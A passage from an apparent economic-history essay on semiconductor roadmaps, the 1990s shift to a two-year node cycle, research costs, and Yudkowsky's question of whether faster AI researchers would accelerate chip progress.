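The roadmaps, too, kept projecting a slower cycle. SEMATECH had set out in 1992 to shorten the cycle from three years to two, and by the end of the decade new nodes were arriving about every two years. But the 1999 ITRS used a three-year cycle from then on and put the 130-nanometre node in 2002. A year later the ITRS committee brought that node forward to 2001 and considered three scenarios for later nodes, all of which returned to a three-year cycle, including the one labelled "most aggressive".

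The table compares two editions with the dates Hutcheson gave in 2005. The 1999 edition's node sizes are in brackets where they differ slightly.

| | 130 nm | 90 nm | 65 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 ITRS | 2002 | 2005 (100 nm) | 2008 (70 nm) |
| 2001 ITRS | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
| Hutcheson | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 |

The ITRS dated its nodes by memory chips in volume production, and Hutcheson doesn't define his dates, so a one-year gap between rows may mean little. The intervals between nodes are more informative, at three years in both editions and two in Hutcheson's dates.

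ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition* (2003) predicted no further acceleration, because the industry was struggling through the worst recession in its history. The roadmap still expected 90-nanometre memory in 2004. The 2005 edition proposed a transition until 2010, followed by the three-year cycle. In 2009 Flamm wrote that recent roadmaps still showed nodes two years apart at first and three years apart later.

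Flamm interprets these forecasts as failed attempts to get off a "technology treadmill". That fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which publishing a slower date gives each rival a target to beat. Doering thought this might have happened, and that the roadmap may have encouraged the faster cycle by putting "a stake in the ground" for companies to pass.

But the committees may simply have been forecasting cautiously, using the historical rate when they couldn't agree on another, as their predecessors did in 1994. The 2001 edition says it was written "in the spirit of a challenge", to ask what the industry had to develop to stay on Moore's law. People trying to slow the industry would probably not have described their work that way. Whatever the committees intended, the three-year dates did not slow the companies down.

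### A company that could go faster alone

A chipmaker that could finish a node a year before everybody else would benefit from its lead only if it could get its suppliers to move early too. In the illustration, its profit falls to 1 if it depends on a toolmaker that is still planning for the usual date, but it earns 5 if it can get the machines.

Large companies used to do this. George Scalise of the SIA recalled at the same meeting that IBM had led the change from four-inch to six-inch wafers and that Intel had largely driven the next one. Flamm adds in his 2004 analysis that only the very largest firms tried to coordinate a new generation by themselves, spending a lot and accepting that others would benefit substantially. A toolmaker that has developed a machine for one customer also wants to sell it to that customer's rivals, so the leader pays for the early start but keeps its advantage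 only until the rivals receive their machines. By the time of the 300-millimetre wafer, the cost was too high for any one company.

Companies could still move ahead alone where they depended less on new machines. A transistor's speed depends strongly on the length of its gate, the part that switches the current, and chipmakers had found ways to make gates shorter than the finest lines their equipment could print. Doering noted that, on a two-year cycle, gate length might shrink faster than other dimensions. This is roughly what you'd expect if rivals were racing wherever their suppliers didn't hold them back.

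The roadmap's rule for dating nodes may also make the industry look more uniform than it was. Under the 2000 update, a node counted as in production when a factory shipped more than 10,000 chips a month and a second company started production within three months. A company a year ahead of all the others would not have met this definition on its own.

### Why two years and not one

Neither table explains why the cycle is two years long. Between a chipmaker and a toolmaker, a one-year or four-year cycle would be just as stable if both expected it. But if being faster were always more profitable, two rival chipmakers on a two-year cycle should move to one year, then to six months, and continue until a shorter cycle was impossible or the lead was no longer worth its cost.

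Doering thought two years was about the least time the industry needed to complete the research and development for a generation, and perhaps not quite enough to improve everything evenly. If so, rivalry made companies go as fast as they could, and the technology limited them to about one generation every two years.

This can't be the whole answer, because companies work on several nodes at once. Two teams that each need two years could deliver a node every year if they started a year apart. But the company would have to pay for both teams, and the later team would start before the earlier one had finished learning what works. The company would also have only half as long to earn back its investment in each node before the next one arrived. Doering's two years is therefore probably an economic limit as well as a technical one.

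Rivalry also does not easily explain the earlier three-year cycle. If chipmakers always race to the limit, they should have moved to a two-year cycle sooner, unless three years was the limit then. But the Micro Tech planners of 1991 believed that the industry could go faster. The supplier table fits this period better. Everyone expected three years, and no company could profitably depart from that schedule on its own. Once enough firms expected two years, suppliers prepared for it, and rivalry then made it hard to go back. On this account, an industry can stay at a slow pace for a long time, but it can't easily return to that pace after speeding up.

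The pace did eventually slow. In July 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the company's last two transitions had brought its cadence closer to two and a half years than two (Fortune, 2015). If the work had become harder, the shortest feasible cycle had grown longer, and the race continued at a slower speed. Intel may also have felt less pressure from its rivals, in which case slowing down would have hurt it less than assumed in the rival table.

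## Did the roadmaps change the pace or only record it?

The cycle shortened from three years to two during the 1990s, shortly after American chipmakers began to plan together, so the decade is the best available test of whether a roadmap can speed up an industry. The roadmaps' published dates mostly trailed what companies were already doing. The joint work behind those dates may have helped the companies go faster, but its effects are hard to separate from those of competition and better equipment.

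### SEMATECH's two-year goal

SEMATECH changed its focus several times in its first years, and Flamm judges that it was not always effective. In 1992 a new chief executive, William Spencer, reorganised the consortium and introduced a long-range plan known as SEMATECH II. The plan called for members to bring new nodes into their factories every two years instead of every three, a goal that outsiders could later check.

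The roadmap was central to this plan, yet the 1994 edition still spaced the nodes three years apart and scheduled 250 nanometres for 1998. Companies reached that node in 1997. The 1997 edition adopted the two-year cycle for 180 nanometres and later nodes, but in 1999 the committee went back to three years.

| Edition | Next node | Interval assumed | Date in the roadmap | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
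| 1994 NTRS | 250 nm | 3 years | 1998 | 1997 |
| 1997 NTRS | 180 nm | 2 years | 1999 | 1999 |
| 1999 ITRS | 130 nm | 3 years | 2002 | 2001 |

Only the edition that repeated the industry's most recent interval between nodes gave the right date. From 1997 on, anyone who ignored the roadmaps and assumed that each node would take as long as the last would have dated both the 180 and 130 nanometre nodes correctly.

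If chipmakers had followed the published tables, new chip generations would have arrived a year later in 1998 and again in 2002. But SEMATECH's members had been aiming for a two-year cycle since 1992, regardless of the table, and their suppliers sat in the same working groups. The companies may therefore have coordinated on a faster pace than the one they published.

In 2004, Flamm wrote that it may be impossible to determine how much the coordination contributed. He thought announcing specific new targets might have been enough by itself to change the pace, because it gave suppliers a reason to prepare for a shorter cycle. In 2009 he was more confident, and concluded that the roadmap "appears to have succeeded in altering the tempo of innovation".

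As a US official, Flamm helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies, and he later worked with the consortium as a consultant. That policy is separate from the two-year goal, but his involvement gave him inside knowledge and a reason to think well of SEMATECH.

### Intel sped up first

If companies were already moving faster before 1992, SEMATECH's goal can't have been the original cause. The roadmap committees first put the start of the two-year cycle in 1995, but after 2004 they moved it to 1998. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, prefers the mid-1990s.

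Part of the confusion is that companies did not all speed up together. Intel had stopped making memory chips in 1985, and by the late 1980s its factories were well behind those of the memory makers. It then began adopting new nodes about every two years, while the others continued to do so every three. Flamm compares the date of Intel's first processor at each node with the date memory makers first used that node. The last column below is the difference between the two dates.

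| Node | Intel's first processors | Intel's lag | Memory makers' first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nm | 1989 | 2 years | 1987 |
| 800 nm | 1991 | 3 years | 1988 |
| 350 nm | 1995 | 1 year | 1994 |
| 250 nm | 1997 | none | 1997 |

By these dates, memory makers took six years to move two nodes, from 800 to 350 nanometres, and another three to reach 250, so they were still on the old three-year cycle in 1997. They beat the 1994 roadmap by a year at 250 nanometres because they were already a year ahead of it at 350. The well-known early arrival of the 250-nanometre node would then not show that the cycle had shortened for memory makers, whose chips the roadmap used to date its nodes. That would explain why the committees later moved the start of the shorter cycle to 1998. But the dates are in whole years, and a company can first use a node well before large-scale production, so the dates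 could be off by a year, which would be enough to break the three-year pattern.

Intel's acceleration also seems to have begun before SEMATECH's plan. Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* lists the equipment generations that Intel adopted from 1971 to 2008. Intel's line width fell by 12% a year from 1971 to 1989, from 10 micrometres to 1 micrometre, and then by about 16% a year to 0.18 micrometres in 1999. These rates are close to the ITRS rates for a three-year and a two-year cycle. Intel was a leading member of SEMATECH, so the consortium's 1992 goal may partly have described what Intel was already doing.

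A company that is behind can speed up more easily than the leader, because it can buy machines that others have already tested in production. Intel lost this advantage when it caught up in 1997. It still kept to a roughly two-year cycle until 2014, but after 1997 this required suppliers to develop new machines faster than before. If joint planning affected the pace, it probably did so in those years, when everybody needed equipment that did not yet exist.

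### What the price data add

Economists first noticed the faster cycle by looking at prices. Flamm calculated how quickly the prices of different semiconductors changed each year, adjusting for quality so that a better chip at the same price counted as a cheaper one.

| Product | 1991–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% |
| Memory chips | −8% | −48% |
| Other logic chips (MOS) | −7% | −19% |
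| Power transistors | −1% | −10% |
| Thyristors and rectifiers | −1% | −13% |
| Optoelectronics (parts that emit or detect light) | +3% | −10% |

Prices of nearly everything fell faster after 1995. Even the price of rectifiers, in the lower rows, began to fall about 12 percentage points faster, although these simple parts, which convert alternating current into direct current, gain little from finer lines. Flamm takes the widespread change as a sign that better manufacturing reached the whole industry, but some general pressure, such as weaker demand or stronger competition, was probably lowering all semiconductor prices, including those of processors and memory. The faster cycle is therefore unlikely to account for the whole change in the top two rows.

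For microprocessors, Flamm estimates how much the cycle did contribute. He uses a simple model of manufacturing cost to work out how much cheaper a given set of transistors became, and attributes the rest of the price fall to better chip designs and everything else. Cheaper manufacturing accounts for roughly half. Of that half, he attributes between one-sixth and one-third to the change from a three-year to a two-year cycle. The cycle's share of the whole decline is therefore

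lower estimate: 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, or about 8%

upper estimate: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or about 17%

We would expect the upper estimate if the two-year cycle had applied throughout the period. A two-year cycle produces three nodes in six years, compared with two on a three-year cycle, so one node in three is due to the faster pace. Allowing for compounding, microprocessor prices would have fallen by 55% to 59% a year on the old three-year cycle, instead of 62%.

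Flamm thinks this understates the benefit of new manufacturing technology, because smaller transistors were also faster and the calculation attributes that gain to design. But 8% to 17% is a generous estimate of what the roadmaps achieved through cheaper transistors, because it assumes the roadmaps caused the entire change in the cycle. If half of that change would have happened anyway, they accounted for only 4% to 8% of the price cuts over the four years, although a shorter cycle matters more the longer it lasts.

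Prices also depend on profit margins. *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2002) found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially. There is evidence of both effects in the accounts of Micron, the largest American memory maker. Its cost per transistor fell by nearly 25% a year from 1990 to 1995 and by nearly twice that rate from 1995 to 2001, as expected with a shorter cycle. But its markup rose in the first period and fell in the second, and this change explains most of the faster fall in memory prices.

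Node dates are better evidence about the cycle than prices are, because a shrinking margin can explain a price but not the early arrival of a new node. Microprocessor prices fell much more slowly for a time between 2003 and 2005, while new nodes kept arriving every two years. Economists also disagree about what happened to prices afterwards. Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope* describes work by Sichel, Byrne and Oliner, who adjusted processor prices for measured performance and found that they kept falling rapidly after the mid-2000s. The official index had shown a slowdown, partly because Intel stopped cutting the price of a chip as it aged. Flamm finds a marked slowdown in his own data and thinks that a finding of unchanged rapid decline is probably due to variables missing from the statistical model.

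### Competition, or better machines?

Competition could have shortened the cycle without any roadmap. Flamm notes that Korean companies had become major chipmakers by the 1990s and that Taiwanese companies were growing quickly, so American firms had good reason to introduce new technology sooner. Intel had been three years behind the memory makers and caught up with them, which fits this explanation, as does Doering's remark that the two-year cycle was "purely competitive".

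Pillai doubts that the rivalry between Intel and AMD was responsible. Goettler and Gordon, two economists who modelled the microprocessor market, found that competition from AMD reduced Intel's innovation. AMD began the 1990s behind Intel and had caught up by the end of the decade. If the model is right, Intel should have slowed down in those years, but the performance of its processors grew by 50% a year, compared with 28% before 1990. Pillai's argument depends heavily on that one model and doesn't cover the Korean and Taiwanese companies.

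Pillai gives the credit to the companies that make chipmaking equipment. In Pillai's model, these companies produce improvements at random moments but at a steady average rate, and each improvement shrinks the smallest possible transistor by the same proportion. Switching to new equipment costs Intel a great deal, so it waits until several improvements have accumulated. The average time between switches is then

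years between switches = improvements Intel waits for ÷ improvements per year

Pillai estimates that Intel waits for four improvements before switching. Its switches were 4.35 years apart on average before 1990, which implies 4 ÷ 4.35 = 0.92 improvements a year. For 1990 to 2000 the estimate is 1.96 a year, or a switch about every two years. On this account, Intel switched more often because the equipment makers it bought from were improving their products about twice as fast.

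The weakness of this estimate is that Pillai inferred the equipment makers' pace from Intel's purchases, with only 13 intervals and no complete list of the improvements Intel skipped. Pillai argues that Intel wasn't just buying more often, because its steps stayed roughly the same size. But the steps did get somewhat smaller, since each switch multiplied transistor size by about 0.6 before 1990 and by about 0.7 afterwards. Intel's line width therefore shrank only about a third faster per year after 1989, even though the switches came twice as often. The equipment makers probably did speed up, but by much less than a factor of two.

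Better machines and coordination are also not really separate explanations, since SEMATECH had put more and more of its effort into equipment and materials even before 1992, and this may be one reason its suppliers improved faster. Pillai's model takes the rate of improvement as given, so it can show that the rate changed but not why. Suppliers could have worked faster because the consortium helped them, because chipmakers were competing for their machines, or because optical printing had more room for improvement than people expected. In that last case, the opportunity was open to anyone, as the Micro Tech planners had believed in 1991.

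Pillai points out that the roadmap planners of the 1990s had not foreseen the acceleration, so the published dates are unlikely to have caused it. Joint work on equipment could still have contributed. The most plausible account is that Intel and its rivals had the motive to go faster, and that the working groups later made it easier for suppliers to keep up. None of these sources establishes how much longer the acceleration would have taken without the groups.

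### The targets the industry missed

If a shared target date helps speed up technology, the effect is easiest to see when the work gets harder. By the 2010s, the industry had missed several of its most important targets.

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints with light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines used. Its developers hoped to have it in factories in the 2000s, but chipmakers first used it in volume production around 2019. The delay did not stop the two-year cycle at the time. Pillai's list of equipment shows that Intel kept using 193-nanometre light and printed its 45-nanometre processors of 2007 in two passes. As with the 0.35-micrometre node in the 1990s, the planners had a better idea of when the node would arrive than of how it would be made.

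Another was the 450-millimetre wafer. Larger wafers had been the industry's main way of keeping costs down, because each increase in size sharply reduced the cost of processing a given area of silicon. In 2005, Intel's head of manufacturing technology expected 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre node. Intel began making 22-nanometre chips in 2012 without them, and nobody had introduced them by 2020. Toolmakers that had spent money on the 300-millimetre wafer too early had good reason to be wary of another target date.

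Flamm reproduces figures that Intel gave its shareholders in 2015, which show how costs changed in the meantime. All values are relative to the 130-nanometre node, the last node at which Intel changed its wafer size.

| Node | Year | Processing cost per unit of area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
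| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Intel introduced a new node every two years throughout, but without the traditional gains. Down to 22 nanometres, the area of a transistor shrank by 38% at each node, whereas a full shrink would have halved it. Flamm attributes this mainly to the increasingly complex wiring of processors. Processing a given area of silicon also became more expensive with each node. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by 14% to 18% a year until 2012. On a two-year cycle with full shrinks and constant processing costs, it would have fallen by 29% a year.

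As the work got harder, Intel kept to its schedule for about a decade and accepted smaller savings, which is roughly what one would expect of a company that treats the date as the target. The dates alone showed no sign of the difficulty until 2014. Intel's figures need some caution, though. Flamm finds it puzzling that the area fell by exactly the same percentage five times in a row, and suspects that Intel used a long-run trend instead of measured averages.

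Companies that buy their chips from contract manufacturers were more pessimistic. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all complained publicly that manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. A Samsung manager said that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres and would continue to rise. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation for their graphics chips, keeping them on the same node from 2011 to 2016. For these customers, the cycle was already much longer than the manufacturers' dates suggested.

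Eventually Intel missed the dates too. Since 2007 it had advertised its two-year schedule as "tick-tock", with a new node one year and a new processor design the next. It shipped its first 14-nanometre chips in 2014 and gave up tick-tock in its 2016 annual report. When Flamm was writing, Intel expected its 10-nanometre processors no earlier than late 2019, about five years after the first 14-nanometre chips. Intel had more control over this schedule than any committee had ever had over one, and had promised it to customers and investors, but still couldn't keep to it.

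### Did the end of the ITRS slow the industry down?

The ITRS and the two-year cycle ended at about the same time. The last ITRS edition was dated 2015, but Flamm counts an incomplete 2012 release as the last official roadmap and says that Intel and others reportedly withdrew around then. The two-year cycle ended two years after that release. Based on timing alone, the loss of coordination could have caused the slowdown.

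Lead times make it unlikely that the end of the ITRS caused the first delays. Toolmakers had needed up to seven years to develop a new kind of machine for the 0.35-micrometre node. With a seven-year lead time, work on equipment for the 14-nanometre node of 2014 would have begun around 2007, when the ITRS was still running normally. The 450-millimetre wafer had also missed its date by 2012. The end of the ITRS could more easily have affected the 10-nanometre node, which was due in 2016 on the old cycle, but much of the work on that node must have started before 2012.

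The causation may have run mostly the other way. As new nodes became more expensive, fewer companies could afford them, and a handful of very large chipmakers can deal directly with their suppliers, as Intel, Samsung and TSMC did when they invested in ASML. A worldwide committee is most useful when many buyers depend on the same equipment, and by the 2010s there were fewer such buyers. The end of the ITRS may still have made some problems worse. A new wafer size, for instance, needs many companies to move together, and it is the only large change that dropped off the schedule and never returned.

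The leading companies' later progress also suggests that the pace didn't depend on the ITRS. TSMC began volume production of its 7-nanometre generation in 2018, 5 nanometres in 2020, 3 nanometres at the end of 2022 and 2 nanometres at the end of 2025, so the intervals grew from about two years to two and a half and then three. TSMC managed the two-year step without the ITRS while Intel, which used many of the same suppliers, was years late. Much of Intel's delay must therefore have come from its own problems. TSMC's later steps probably took longer because the work got harder. The lack of a roadmap doesn't explain the slowdown, because there was no ITRS during the two-year step either.

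Intel's 18A process and Samsung's 2-nanometre process also went into production in the second half of 2025, so the three companies are again releasing comparable generations at nearly the same time. In April 2025 TSMC announced that its next generation, A14, would follow in 2028. This fits imec's expectation of a new generation about every three years. The leading chipmakers have returned to roughly the three-year cycle that the ITRS first forecast in 1999, but each generation brings much less than a traditional node, which doubled the density. TSMC claims that a typical chip is only about 1.15 times as dense at 2 nanometres as on the improved version of its 3-nanometre process.

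## What did the industry spend to hold the rate?

If chipmakers treated the doubling as a target, they should have spent more when the next node was hard and less when it was not. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper on how quickly AI systems could improve themselves, Yudkowsky (2013) imagined that Intel had adjusted the growth of its research investment to match what the industry expected of Moore's law, while the difficulty of the work varied much less regularly. Transistor counts would then have risen smoothly because changes in spending made up for changes in difficulty.

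The footnote qualifies his main argument that faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. He thought the hypothesis was testable, since somebody at Intel must have made such decisions, but he saw no obvious way to test it with easily available data. Total research spending is easier to find, and it rose steeply.

### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated how much research the doubling took. They collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided the spending by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of people the companies could have hired with the money, called "effective researchers", although the companies also spent it on machines and materials.

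The blog Nintil rechecked the data for only TSMC and the equipment makers, which leaves out most chip design. By its count, their research spending rose from $81 million in 1995 to $1,263 million in 2015, while the income used for the conversion rose from $48,450 to $92,898.

1995: $81 million ÷ $48,450 ≈ 1,700 effective researchers

2015: $1,263 million ÷ $92,898 ≈ 13,600 effective researchers

Spending rose almost 16-fold, but the number of researchers it could pay for rose about eightfold. Part of that increase comes from the growth of TSMC, which was still a young company in 1995.

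For the whole industry, Bloom and colleagues find that research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They assume that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year throughout. This is a continuously compounded rate, equal to 41% in yearly steps, or a doubling every two years. Their equation is

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Counting the researchers of 1971 as 1, it gives

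1971: 35% = 35% × 1

2014: 35% ≈ 1.9% × 18

The same amount of research thus produced about one-eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity halved roughly every ten years. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times the effort would have produced growth of 630% a year, and transistor counts would have doubled every 40 days. The published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), also reports that research effort rose more than 18-fold.

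An eighteenfold increase is still small compared with the growth in transistors. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the count by about three million. Yudkowsky noted the same gap at Intel, where investment grew exponentially but more slowly than computing power. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with observing that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

The size of the increase depends on which spending counts.

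| Spending counted | Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18× |
| Only the share suggested by each firm's semiconductor patents | 8× |
| All research by chip companies, with conglomerates given less weight | 26× |
| Intel alone, by patent share | 347× |

The last row is the only one about Intel, the company in Yudkowsky's footnote, and it is the least useful. In 1971 Intel was a small new company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. Most of the 347-fold increase therefore reflects its growth into one of the largest chipmakers, which makes the increase a poor measure of how much harder its work became.

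Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show that four assumptions could reverse the result. They start from the patent-based figure of eight and halve it, assuming that much semiconductor research now goes into solar cells, sensors and other products. They then assume that the average researcher became only a quarter as productive because talented people moved to other fields, and that ageing companies halved everyone's effectiveness again. Together, these assumptions imply that the underlying work became twice as easy. Guzey and colleagues do not believe this, and find it implausible that the effort needed for a doubling stayed constant. They offer the calculation to show how fragile the 18-fold figure is.

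The last two adjustments make no difference when Moore's law is treated as an industry target. A company that needs four times as many researchers because they are less talented still has to pay them, or pay for whatever replaces them. Only the first two adjustments change the estimate of what the industry spent on transistor density, and the increase is still fourfold after both.

A more serious criticism is that the result, as a measure of human inventiveness, depends heavily on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. But the industry's target was itself a percentage growth rate, so the percentage definition is the right one for working out what it cost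 to stay on schedule.

### Factories, and who could still afford them

The industry had to pay for factories as well as research. According to Irei, the cost of a chip factory doubled every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, and reached $14 billion in 2015. Doubling every four years means growing 19% a year. In 2005, Hutcheson projected that chip sales would grow 6.5% a year. If both rates hold and companies spend a fixed share of their sales on factories, the number of new factories they can afford halves about every six years.

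Factories also became larger, so part of the higher price bought more output. Rock's law implies that a factory cost eight times as much in 2014 as in 2002, but Intel's processing cost per unit of area rose only 2.5-fold over those years. If factories made up a constant share of that cost, a new factory in 2014 must have processed about three times as much silicon as one in 2002. A smaller company without enough customers to fill such a factory might have had to pay for capacity it couldn't use.

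Some companies gave up manufacturing. AMD used to make its own processors but now has TSMC make them, as Nintil points out. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced chips.

The industry spent more in total, but having fewer manufacturers helped keep the schedule affordable, because each could spread the fixed cost over more chips. In 2005, the ITRS committee also hoped that the roadmap would encourage companies to invest in research jointly and share the financial burden more evenly.

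### What better design tools were worth

The industry published an estimate of how much better tools had saved in chip design. The 2011 design chapter of the ITRS put the cost of designing the hardware for a typical chip in a portable consumer device at $25.7 million. The committee estimated that the same work would have cost about $7.7 billion, or 300 times as much, without the advances in design methods and software made between 1993 and 2009. Writing the software for the chip brought the actual total to $39.8 million.

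The committee used a cost model that it had maintained since 2001. It defined a reference chip, listed the improvements in design technology and estimated how much each had raised a designer's output. In simplified form, the calculation is

design cost = (size of the design ÷ output per designer) × cost of a designer + cost of the tools

The committee got the higher figure by removing the improvements while keeping the chip and the year the same. If the whole difference comes from designers' output, that output rose 300-fold in 16 years, doubling about every 1.9 years, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. This also fits the chapter's requirement that design productivity more than double with each generation to keep design costs from growing exponentially.

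The $7.7 billion is best read as a productivity ratio expressed in dollars, because no company would have spent that much to design one consumer chip. A company facing that cost would have built a simpler chip, reused more circuits from older ones or taken longer. The model excludes these choices, so the actual saving was much smaller than the difference between the two figures.

The committee could have counted some of the gain as time. The same chapter suggests, as a deliberately simple example, that a week of design time is worth roughly 1% of a chip's performance. By that rule, saving ten weeks would be worth about 10% in performance to a company that released its chip earlier. The chapter also says that design tools can help as soon as they exist, whereas a new node has to wait until all its parts are ready. Companies could therefore have used better design tools to finish sooner. The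 committee chose to count the benefit as money in its model, and that choice doesn't show what companies did with their tools.

The figures are also uncertain. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports complaints at that year's Design Automation Conference about how little data there was on design costs. Several people told the writer that the ITRS figures relied on one company's input and a single design. This is hearsay, and the writer still considered the data accurate. But the committee was also making a case for design technology. It called design cost the greatest threat to the roadmap and complained that companies invested more in manufacturing technology than in design.

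The $25.7 million is probably more reliable than the factor of 300, because it is closer to a figure a company could look up in its accounts. The factor of 300 combines many separate estimates, and their errors multiply. If the committee had overrated each of ten improvements by 20%, the combined error would be a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6.2, and the true ratio would be about 50.

### Did the target set the budget?

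A constant growth rate with rising effort would fit an industry in which companies spent whatever the schedule required. It would also fit an industry with no target, in which the work got harder while growing sales paid for more research. Bloom and colleagues favour something like the second account. They think demand for better chips grew so fast that the gains were worth pursuing even as research productivity fell.

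They add a term to their equation to describe how the work gets harder:

growth rate = *a* × *A*^(−β) × number of researchers

Here *A* is the number of transistors on a chip, *a* is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress makes further progress harder. For chips they estimate β at 0.2, meaning a 1% increase in transistors lowers research productivity by 0.2%. This is the lowest β they report for any case in which research productivity fell. For the US economy as a whole, β is above 3. Chips were comparatively easy to improve, but research productivity still fell quickly because the industry improved them so much.

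When growth is steady, the equation reduces to

growth in researchers = β × growth in transistors

7% = 0.2 × 35%

If sales determine the budget, companies can afford 7% more research each year, and transistor counts grow by 7% ÷ 0.2 = 35% a year. With only 3.5% more research each year, growth would eventually settle at 17.5%, a doubling every four years. If the target determines the budget, companies commit to 35% growth and need 7% more research each year to achieve it. The equation is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from long-run averages whether sales or the target determined the budget.

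Yearly figures for both spending and growth could show whether spending followed uneven changes in difficulty, as Yudkowsky supposed, but this study doesn't have both. Bloom and colleagues set growth at 35% in every year, so their measure of productivity is just the inverse of spending. If the industry had doubled its research budget in one year for no good reason, the calculation would have shown the work becoming twice as hard.

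The assumption of steady growth also leaves out the acceleration of the 1990s. Moving from a three-year to a two-year cycle makes the growth rate from shrinking transistors 50% higher. If overall growth had also risen by 50% between 1971 and 2014, research productivity would have fallen 12-fold instead of 18-fold, because some of the extra money would have paid for faster growth.

Other evidence gives the target account some support. The 2005 ITRS says that quadrupling the bits on a memory chip at every node made the chips larger, until their size began to hurt the economics. Many companies then paid to introduce new nodes every two or two and a half years, instead of every three, to limit the growth in chip size. Firms trying to keep up a rate would behave this way, but firms that only wanted cheaper bits might have done the same. The explanation also comes from a committee writing several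 years after the event.

The 2001 recession also suggests that current sales didn't set the pace of new nodes. By Hutcheson's dates, the next nodes still arrived two years apart after that slump, the industry's worst. But companies had paid for much of the research before the slump, and they may have based their budgets on the sales they expected over a decade.

Hutcheson's projections also imply that research would take a growing share of sales, rising by about two-thirds over ten years. A company might allow this if it were committed to a schedule rather than to spending a fixed share of its income on research. However, the projections were a forecast and don't show what companies actually spent.

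There was a limit to what a larger budget could achieve. By Nintil's figures, Intel's research spending grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while AMD's grew only 2.4-fold. Intel spent far more than any other company in the data, yet its two-year cycle ended in the last years of that period. Most plausibly, companies used the target to plan spending from one node to the next, while long-run sales determined how long they could afford to keep to it.

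### What company records could show

The two accounts predict different reactions to surprises. If a node is harder than expected, a company with a fixed date adds people and money, while a company with a fixed budget lets the date slip. If the node is easier, the company with the fixed date spends less, and the one with the fixed budget finishes early. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher would need the planned date and budget for each node, every later revision, and the reasons managers gave for it.

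Chipmakers unexpectedly reached the 0.35-micrometre node with their existing printing method. Their internal budgets would show whether they kept the money this saved, moved it to the next node or used it to start production earlier. Records from 2001 would show whether managers protected research for the next node while they cut other spending, and whether anybody proposed a later date to save money.

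It would also help to know whether budget discussions began with the target date or with the money available. Planners may have worked out what a given date required and then asked for the money, or the finance department may have allotted a percentage of expected sales and the engineers promised what they could do with it. Yearly totals could look the same in both cases.

A weaker test is still possible without company records. In the roadmaps, experts marked in red the requirements that had no known solution, which gives a measure of difficulty made in advance. A researcher could compare the number of red cells for each node with later research spending and the date the node arrived. Yudkowsky's hypothesis would gain support if nodes with more red cells cost more but came on time, and lose support if they cost no more and came late. The count would be crude, because one red cell can stand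 for a small problem and another for the replacement of a whole printing technology.

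## Would AI researchers make the next chip cheaper or bring it sooner?

Yudkowsky argues that faster engineers would bring the next node sooner, because chips improve through the work of engineers. The roadmaps are some reason to expect lower research spending instead, since companies often planned around an agreed date. Whether companies choose speed or savings depends mostly on what it costs them to hurry a project, what they lose by waiting, and how much of the cycle can be shortened by research.

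### "A function of the engineers"

Yudkowsky recalls a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his forecasts of accelerating technology. Kurzweil had a graph that extended the historical trend of Moore's law and marked when a $1,000 computer would be as powerful as a human brain, a thousand times as powerful, and a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the trend past the point where some minds would have a billion times as much computing power as a human brain.

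Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that the work might get harder as fast as the machines got better at it, which would leave the dates unchanged. Yudkowsky adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two should cancel out. More complex chips require more knowledge and better tools, which engineers acquire by thinking and experimenting. The historical rate shows how quickly engineers did that work when their thinking speed stayed constant. He argued that the rate "should be a function of the engineers", so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. His extreme example was minds that run a million times as fast as a human's and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He thought it would be odd if they still took 18 months to produce the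 next generation of chips.

Kurzweil's answer can be compared with β, Bloom and colleagues' measure of how quickly progress makes further progress harder. If AI researchers ran on the chips and worked faster in proportion to the transistor count, growth would stay constant only if β were 1, meaning that each doubling made the next one twice as hard. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips, so each doubling is only about 15% harder than the last. The work may get harder faster than that near physical limits, but β would have to be five times as high for the dates of future doublings to stay the same.

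### A deliberately naive sum

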